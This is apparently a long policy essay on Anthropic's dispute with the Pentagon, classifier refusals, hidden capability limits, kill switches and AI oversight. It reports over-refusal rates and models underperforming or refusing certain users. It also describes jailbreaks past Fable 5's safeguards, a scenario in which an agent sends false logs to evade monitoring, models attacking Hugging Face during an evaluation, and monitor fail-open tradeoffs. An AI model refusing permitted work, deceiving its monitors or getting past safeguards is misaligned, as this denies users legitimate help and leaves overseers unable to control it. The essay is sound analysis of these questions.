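Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Part of his evidence was a conversation in which Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that the conversation raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that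 the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to how the department had used Claude.

Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. He stated that once Anthropic hands a model to the department or a contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's position that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys a model.

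The claim is believable because these models run on systems that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic can refuse a prompt that the Lisbon company sends it, but a classified copy of Claude is more like the designer's old Photoshop disc, which keeps working whether or not Adobe wants to serve its owner. A cloud company or contractor running the servers might still be able to interrupt the service, but that would be true of any developer's model.

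Government users of the ordinary commercial version are in a weaker position than Claude Gov users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and the agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov also has a monitor, but it can't block anything. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

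The government offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account and changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions of Claude. Government lawyers wrote in a later filing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

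The revised argument is more plausible. Anthropic can't patch a classified model, but it trains the replacement and could secretly train it to fail at tasks Anthropic dislikes. The department decides when to install a new version and tests it first, with help from cloud companies, but such tests can miss a rare flaw. If a hidden flaw appears in one prompt out of a million, testers who try 100,000 random prompts have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. However, every developer of a closed model could plant such a flaw, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

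Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. This complaint doesn't depend on sabotage, because a contract can delay an officer who intends to obey it even if nobody at the vendor can access the software. It is the most convincing part of the government's case, but it is a reason to reject a contract and doesn't show that the vendor is a security threat.

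### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two different statutes. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it therefore filed separate cases, one in a federal court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
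| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Didn't invalidate the exclusion |
| Latest known position | Designation set aside; appeal expected | Exclusion in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

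Judge Rita Lin in California had blocked the government's measures in March while she considered the case. In August she ruled that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She also found procedural failures, since the department had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract.

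Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials had acted largely to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. Her evidence included their statements, such as Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance", and the government's continued interest in Anthropic's products. Her order cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers, and Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

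The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

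In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It is enough to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The lack of a kill switch didn't persuade the judges otherwise. They wrote that the department can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

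The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two courts don't contradict each other about who counts as a supply chain risk. But Lin saw the department's action as retaliation for public criticism, while the majority saw it as an ordinary reaction to a supplier that refused an essential contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deliberate, deceptive acts, not an open refusal to permit certain uses.

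On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Axios expected the government to appeal in the California case (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). So at the start of December 2026, Anthropic had defeated one designation but was still excluded under the other, according to the latest reports.

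### How strong is each side's case?

The department shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose conditions it can't accept. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials or decline their business, but he is concerned about a company that takes the work and keeps a say in it.

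At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Declining to buy Claude would have ended the department's own use of it, with Anthropic's help.

It would not necessarily have removed Claude from other contractors' products, which might include software the military relies on. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid a slow investigation of every such use. Lin was less sympathetic, because Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and ordinary procurement rules already seem to let officials keep out a risky subcontractor. The department may have had a good reason for a broad exclusion, but it doesn't seem to have given that reason when it decided.

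The majority's reading of the law also applies well beyond this dispute. Many vendors restrict how customers may use their products, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling treats open licence terms much like hostile interference. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in court, and its members would benefit from a narrower rule. But Henderson makes the same point and adds that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

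The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of a wartime kill switch. The government first claimed that the company could access a running system, then stopped defending the claim. Its remaining worry, about future versions, is real, but excluding Anthropic doesn't resolve it. The department will still depend on another developer to train its next model, and it will be no better able to check what tendencies that model learned in training.

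The designation also shows that a large customer can cut off a vendor, much as vendors cut off small customers. Anthropic told the court that losing its federal and defence-related business could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in weapons.

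## Can a model be made to refuse certain users?

A developer can make a model refuse almost any kind of request, but the model can't reliably recognise who is making it. A hosted model receives the user's text and whatever the operator (the company running the service) adds. Neither reveals the user's nationality unless someone states it. Developers have therefore mostly built refusals around tasks, such as writing an attack program, and used account checks to decide who gets access.

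If a provider refuses to serve the Canadian engineer in Seattle, her American colleague still gets an answer to the same prompt, whereas if it refuses the task, neither of them gets help with it.

Some tasks are harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. A bank may pay a tester to break into its network, and the tester's requests can look just like a thief's. Anthropic calls such work "high-risk dual use" and accepts that only the person's identity and authorisation separate the two cases. It expects to block these requests for every Fable 5 user, including authorised testers, until it has better ways to limit such work to people it trusts.

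### Training, classifiers and routing

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by giving it many examples of requests with good and bad responses, and adjusting its weights until it usually declines what the developer wants it to decline. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity.

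A trained refusal stays with the model's weights, which is useful when the model runs on somebody else's servers, but it is slow to change. If a developer had trained a model in 2024 to refuse Syrians, the model would have kept refusing them after the US sanctions programme on Syria ended in June 2025, until the developer retrained or replaced it.

A safety classifier runs outside the model, so the developer can retune it without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI.

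Routing sends a flagged request to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges for some refused requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so a business customer may pay for a request that a classifier blocked by mistake.

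A provider could apply any of these methods to particular people if something outside the model identifies them. OpenAI already does this to loosen restrictions for some customers, offering vetted security workers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that permits more hacking-related work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI decides who qualifies as a defender before they use the model, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

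### Why a stated nationality is weak evidence

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse Russian nationals. A user in Lisbon asks it to find the bug in a payroll program, and the model asks for the user's nationality. The user types "Russian", and the model declines. The user then opens a new conversation, pastes in the same program and types "Portuguese", and the model fixes the bug.

The rule delayed an honest person by about a minute, but it wouldn't delay a military intelligence officer, who would give the false answer from the start.

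The same rule can also block the wrong person. A translator at the Lisbon company might upload a client's sworn statement that begins, "I am a citizen of the Russian Federation." The model has no certain way to determine whether this describes the client or the user. Anthropic's current classifiers have a similar weakness. They check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so they can block a request because of text the user never wrote.

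Language is no better as a clue. A prompt in Russian could come from Kyiv, Riga or Brooklyn.

An operator can give the model much stronger evidence by stating in its instructions that it has checked the user's passport. But the account check has then already established whether the user must be excluded. An operator that knows this can refuse the request before it reaches the model, which costs less and avoids the risk that clever wording will change the outcome.

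### What has the law demanded?

No US sanctions or export control rule, and no EU or British sanction on Russia, appears to require a developer to train a model to refuse people by nationality. These laws restrict whom a provider may serve, but the provider can choose how to comply. The June 2026 order came closest, because it required a licence for every foreign person. Anthropic complied by switching the models off rather than changing how they answered.

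A trained refusal would be a poor way to comply with sanctions in any case. OFAC can penalise a provider that breaks the rules unknowingly, so a developer whose model turned away 99 out of 100 blocked customers could still be penalised for serving the last one. The other 99 might still have accounts and paid subscriptions, which the sanctions also forbid.

Some governments require AI models to refuse certain topics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. These refusals depend on the topic, so a Canadian in Shanghai encounters the same restriction as a Chinese citizen.

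The settlement that brought Fable 5 back replaced the order's limit on who could use the model with the new classifier, which sets a tighter limit on what anyone can ask. The Canadian engineer in Seattle regained her access. Her American colleague, whom the order did not cover, also got the model back, but it now blocks more of his ordinary debugging than it did before the shutdown.

### The safety margin and its false alarms

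Anthropic builds a safety margin into its classifiers, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary therefore usually reaches only harmless material. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose programmers send a million requests, 1,000 of which would help an attacker. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 900 of those and 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,990. With a wide margin, it blocks 990 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or 49,950. The wide margin blocks 90 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 444 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That tradeoff may be justified if one harmful answer could shut down a hospital. Wrongly blocking a request also does less harm than wrongly closing an account, because the user can usually get an answer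 from a weaker model.

Fable 5's safeguards made some absurd mistakes early on. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the safeguards interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. The rates were often higher on standard tests, according to Anthropic and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

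| Test of Fable 5, June 2026 | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Some of the tests include work that Anthropic meant to block, so these rates don't measure only errors. But it seems unlikely that a third of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam were dangerous.

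Anthropic narrowed one of the classifiers in August, which cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Doctors now get more help with clinical questions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development. The company plans to give biologists access through vetting, so the answer a user gets would again depend on who they are.

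Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives a reason to question the June settlement. The scale normally gives its lowest grade to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's technique fits this description. If it does, programmers are putting up with extra false alarms to block a technique that Anthropic's own scale would rank as harmless.

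### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on AI research, covering work such as designing specialised chips or the software that spreads training across thousands of machines. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length from the original system card, which listed three possible methods for enforcing these limits. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it ran (a "steering vector"), or apply a small set of extra trained weights.

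According to the card, Fable 5 itself would answer, but less well. This contradicts Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of the result as a silent switch to a less capable model.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, roughly 30% of the affected organisations' requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The real share is probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users.

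Researchers were furious, including some who usually support Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

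Anthropic gave a technical reason for the secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible refusal tells someone trying to evade the limit that a particular wording failed, so he can keep rewording the request until it works. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch a much wider range of requests, and it will block more innocent ones. An invisible limit can be narrower because evaders can't tell when a wording has failed. The problem with visible limits is real. Mowshowitz quotes a user who said Fable 5 would help with research on how models work as long as he never wrote "improve", though the user may have been joking.

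Still, secrecy did harm that Anthropic's percentages didn't measure. Every model sometimes writes bad code, so once users know that a provider may weaken answers on purpose, any AI researcher who gets a strange result has to wonder whether it was an accident. Mowshowitz argues that a visible downgrade would do less damage than this suspicion even if it happened ten times as often, because the user would at worst get an answer from Opus 4.8, which he considers a good model.

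Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days, and flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8. The company warned that the change would cause more false alarms for a while.

The limit formally applied to a task, which Anthropic used to identify rival developers, especially foreign ones, that it wanted to hold back. But an academic in Ohio who asked how to train a large model would have received the same weakened answer as a rival in Beijing.

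### Do models already treat users differently?

Some models have given worse answers to certain people without any announced policy of doing so. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of MIT tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smaller open-weight Llama 3 on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. They put short invented biographies before the questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

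Accuracy fell for users described as less educated or as weaker in English, and fell most when both descriptions applied. Claude 3 Opus also did worse for users from Iran than for Americans with similar schooling. It refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions with no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, versus below 1% for highly educated users.

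Nothing suggests that the developers intended this. The researchers suspect that safety training may teach a model to withhold information from people who seem likely to misunderstand it, even when the model gives other users the right answer. All three models are now old, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography, so the figures are a poor guide to what users would experience today. But many chatbots now store facts about their users between conversations, which could supply much the same information.

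*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found a related pattern in GPT-3.5. When invented users asked for censored or illegal information, the model more often refused those who were younger, female or Asian-American. Even the American football team a user supported could change the refusal rate, an effect the developer is very unlikely to have planned.

In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It varied who the work was for rather than who was asking. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and added details to the prompts, such as a client's location or religious affiliation. Including repeats, it sent each model in the study 30,250 prompts.

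DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such detail. The model also refused about 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike called the refusals an "intrinsic kill switch" because they came from the model's weights rather than an external filter.

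Given China's content rules, DeepSeek may well have deliberately trained the model to refuse, but the flawed code was probably unintended. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught the model to write insecure programs for disfavoured groups. It suggested that negative associations attached to certain names in training may have made the model worse at unrelated work as a side effect. If that is right, training a model to refuse one nationality could also make it write worse code or translations for people the rule was not meant to affect.

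### Honesty and discrimination law

If a model refused users because of their nationality and honestly said so, they would know which word to change to get an answer. A developer would therefore have an even stronger motive for secrecy than Anthropic had with its limits on AI research. The model could instead give no reason, give a false one or answer badly on purpose. Answering badly is the most dangerous option, because a nurse who could have looked up a dosage calculation after a refusal may use the deliberately weakened answer.

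Providers that exclude more users than a government order requires risk breaking discrimination law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate intentionally by national origin, citizenship, immigration status or primary language, among other grounds, and the state's courts have applied it to online businesses. Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race. In California, a provider would have a strong defence if a binding federal order required it to exclude people, but a weaker one if it excluded every Russian speaker as a precaution.

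In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that its export compliance checks had placed unlawful extra demands on some non-citizens, including permanent residents. The Export Administration Regulations do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. The case concerned hiring, which has its own statute, but a model trained to restrict foreigners could easily misclassify a green-card holder in the same way.

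Unintended differences are harder to challenge. The Unruh Act generally requires intent, so a Californian who received worse answers because of a side effect of training would probably lose a lawsuit under it. British law also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage and the business can't justify it. In either country, the user would first have to discover that somebody else was getting better answers.

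### Testing a model that answers people differently

Fable 5 was already hard to test, even though its safeguards depended on the request, not the user. Evaluators had to decide whether fallback answers from Opus 4.8 should count towards Fable 5's score. Vals AI published results both ways. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback answers included and 56% with refusals counted as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th.

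Both scores are correct. One measures what a customer gets with fallback switched on, and the other measures what Fable 5 answers without it. Neither measures the underlying model, and Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score from June may not describe the product sold in September.

To run its safeguards, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions under those terms because a leak would make the test worthless.

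Auditing a model would take many times more work if its answers also depended on the user. An auditor who asks 1,000 questions five times each needs 5,000 answers. To compare 50 nationalities she needs 250,000, and she still won't know whether the provider has recognised her account as a tester's and treated it differently. Typing a nationality into the prompt would test only the model's reaction to those words. To find a rule based on account records, she would need real accounts belonging to people from all 50 countries.

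DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CrowdStrike's researchers could run the model without the filters on DeepSeek's own service and show that the refusals came from the model. Outside testers can't run Fable 5 themselves. They can record that a request failed, but without Anthropic's cooperation they can't establish whether the trained model, a classifier or a rule about their account caused the failure.

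## Does revocable access strengthen or weaken oversight of AI?

Oversight of AI is people's ability to see what AI systems do, test them, and stop them when something goes wrong. Revocable access makes a model easier to stop, since taking it offline stops it at once. But a careless withdrawal can leave people less able to watch and test AI, because testers, safety staff and monitoring software often depend on the same hosted model as everyone else and lose it too.

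### Why some researchers want models kept behind an interface

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) set out the main argument for hosted models. He used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model only through an interface the developer controls. He wanted developers to block dangerous uses while leaving safe ones open, and thought this worked best in the cloud, where users can't modify the software to remove its limits.

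The advantage of revocable access is clearest when a fault appears after release. After Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which applied to every user when the model returned on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have run the model without the classifier and removed the model's safety training. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for less than $200.

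A provider can also compare accounts, which is how Anthropic connected 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers. If those developers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no records to compare.

Withdrawing the model is the most drastic option. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder ones, such as restricting certain users, limiting how often people can send requests, and removing a capability. It advises developers to keep control over access so that these options stay available. Some companies now sell graded switches for AI agents. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch blocks the credentials the agent needs.

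However, structured access mostly helps the provider see what is happening, and outsiders see only what the provider shows them. As a compromise, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed that providers give approved researchers deeper access through a special interface. Researchers could then study more of a model without the provider releasing it, but the provider could still revoke their access.

### Copies the developer doesn't control

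*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a case in which the developer's kill switch fails. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented servers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over those servers. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates login details that nobody has a full list of. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Even if the developer withdrew the original model from all its other customers, this agent would keep running.

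The white paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation. The operator monitors the agent, then revokes its credentials and network access. If that fails, the developer can shut down the model, or the data centre can shut down the facility. After that, network companies can cut the connections and a utility can cut the power.

Colgan and colleagues consider cutting power to a data centre a weak backstop. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If private firms refuse to act, the realistic way to force them is a court order, which takes time. Finding the right building may also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many small sites could host an escaped copy.

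In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the switch into AI chips, which would run only with a valid "operating license", Axios reports. Withholding a licence could stop people running stolen or downloaded weights as well as hosted models, at least on the new chips. But whoever issued the licences could switch off any program on those chips, including a foreign hospital's own open-weight model. That would be a much more powerful kill switch than any AI developer has today.

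### Rivals with the same abilities

Revoking one model also does little if an attacker can use another. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 3. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. Krikorian adds that two Chinese laboratories released capable open-weight models in the same week as the June order. He doesn't claim that any of these models equals Mythos 5, and he accepts that the order could buy time.

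Officials seem to have wanted time to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The lockdown makes sense if defenders can use those weeks to fix their software.

But fixing software had been slow even with Anthropic's help. By late May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97, about 6%. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the projects may eventually fix a larger share. The order also took Mythos 5 from organisations using it for this work. Mozilla had an interest in keeping access, since its Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model in a single Firefox release.

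### When testers and safety staff lose the model

In June the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to both models in the middle of an evaluation. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access just as the company needed people to fix the jailbreak. Krikorian writes that the administration also told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order took effect. The public therefore had less evidence about the models when it most needed to judge whether the order was justified.

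Private companies have interrupted research in similar ways. In March 2023 OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model used in many published studies. Without the model, other researchers couldn't have rerun those experiments. They objected, and OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a research programme.

A company can also shut out critics by revoking their access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order. The commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Whatever its motive, Facebook had interpreted a government order more strictly than the government did, much as Adobe had in Venezuela.

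AI researchers face the same risk when they try to make a model misbehave, because a good test can look exactly like a violation of the provider's terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of suspension discourages this work, and they asked AI companies to promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Such a promise would help with a provider's own bans, but it wouldn't preserve researchers' access when a government orders the whole model offline.

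A government can, however, exempt testers. Commerce showed this was possible on 26 June, when it approved a list of organisations and their foreign employees. It could have put the UK institute on a similar list on 12 June, since the institute was a known partner with few users. Officials who feared leaks might still have refused, but they would have had to decide that an allied government's testers were too risky, rather than cutting them off by default.

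### When a monitor disappears for 18 days

Suppose a freight company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, such as paying invoices and rerouting containers, and 10 of those actions are harmful. The agents run on an open-weight model on the company's own machines. A hosted model from another developer checks every action before it takes effect and catches 90% of the harmful ones, so one gets through each day. Then the hosted model becomes unavailable for 18 days, as Fable 5 did in June.

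| What the company does for 18 days | Harmful actions missed | Actions held up by halting |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original monitor (no cut-off) | 18 | 0 |
| Uses a substitute that catches 70% | 54 | 0 |
| Runs the agents with no monitor | 180 | 0 |
| Halts the agents | 0 | 180,000 |

A system fails open if it keeps running without its safety check, and fails closed if it stops until the check returns. Failing open lets all 180 harmful actions through, while failing closed prevents them but also delays 179,820 harmless actions, or 999 for each harmful one. If each delay costs the company $1, failing closed is better only if the average harmful action costs more than $999.

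A substitute makes halting harder to justify because it would catch 126 of the 180 harmful actions, so halting would prevent only 54 more. The company would delay 3,330 harmless actions for each of those 54. Halting would be worthwhile only if the average harmful action cost more than $3,330.

The company could also halt only the riskiest work. Suppose 500 of the daily actions are large payments or deletions of records, and 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among them. If the company halts those 500 and uses the substitute monitor for the rest, it misses about 11 harmful actions over the 18 days (2 × 30% × 18), fewer than with the original monitor, but it delays 9,000 actions. This works only if the company has decided in advance which actions are risky and has already tested the substitute. Without that preparation, an engineer facing a backlog of invoices might well leave everything running.

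If the agents and the monitor had both used the withdrawn model, they would have stopped together. But using different models is often good safety practice, because a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots or even help them hide something. Buying the monitor from another developer reduces that danger, but it also means the monitor can be withdrawn while the agents keep working.

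The June shutdown probably disabled few monitors, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year could disable far more.

Governments also have to choose whether safety reviews fail open or closed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. This review would fail open, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It would depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A review that failed closed would give developers a strong reason to help CAISI finish, but a short-staffed agency could then delay a safe model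 for months.

### Do users move to models nobody watches?

When a programmer replaces Fable 5 with a downloaded model, Anthropic's classifiers no longer check his requests. If he runs the model himself, no provider keeps a record of them. The Chinese models released that week gave people this option just as they had a reason to look for one. But no one has published a count of how many users moved to open-weight models during the 18 days.

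The number may well have been small, since most customers could switch to another hosted model, such as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, whose provider also checks for misuse. People who want to avoid monitoring had a reason to leave before the order. Repeated cutoffs are the greater danger. A company that loses its model once may wait for it to come back, but one that expects to lose it every few months has good reason to install a model it controls, and nobody outside the company will be able to see how it uses that model.

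### A switch without published standards

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government acted on a third party's claim and applied export controls to one company without publishing criteria. It expects companies to be more likely to game rules or obey them selectively when the rules look arbitrary. The June order also came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of frontier models.

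Shutting down a model over a reported jailbreak could leave officials less well informed. They learned about the jailbreak from Amazon, and the shutdown that followed hurt a company Amazon had invested in. The next company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell the government. Anthropic has promised to report "significant" jailbreaks, but if a report can lead to a shutdown the same evening, its staff have an incentive to classify fewer jailbreaks as significant. There is no public evidence that the shutdown has discouraged reporting.

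Krikorian wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Officials might reply that they can't publish evidence about a cyberweapon or wait for a hearing while someone uses it. They have a point, but they could still give written reasons and allow a prompt review afterwards. In sanctions cases, US law already lets the government show classified evidence to a judge in private.

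Transformer makes the strongest argument for government power despite these faults. It argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks everyone else must bear, so some form of licensing may be necessary. But it calls the June version the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after customers had started using the model.

### Who could order an emergency shutdown?

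In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. That week U.S. House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. The bill mainly concerns emergency shutdowns. Other proposals include a Senate bill and an executive order by California's governor, but the House bill sets out an unusually detailed procedure.

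It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, end users' access to it or suspend particular accounts. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take proportionate action. A covered incident can be any of the following:

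- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended behaviour causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Behaviour during structured testing doesn't count.

The table compares the bill with the June order and with two essays by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

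| Order or proposal | Who decides | Standard | Appeal or other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
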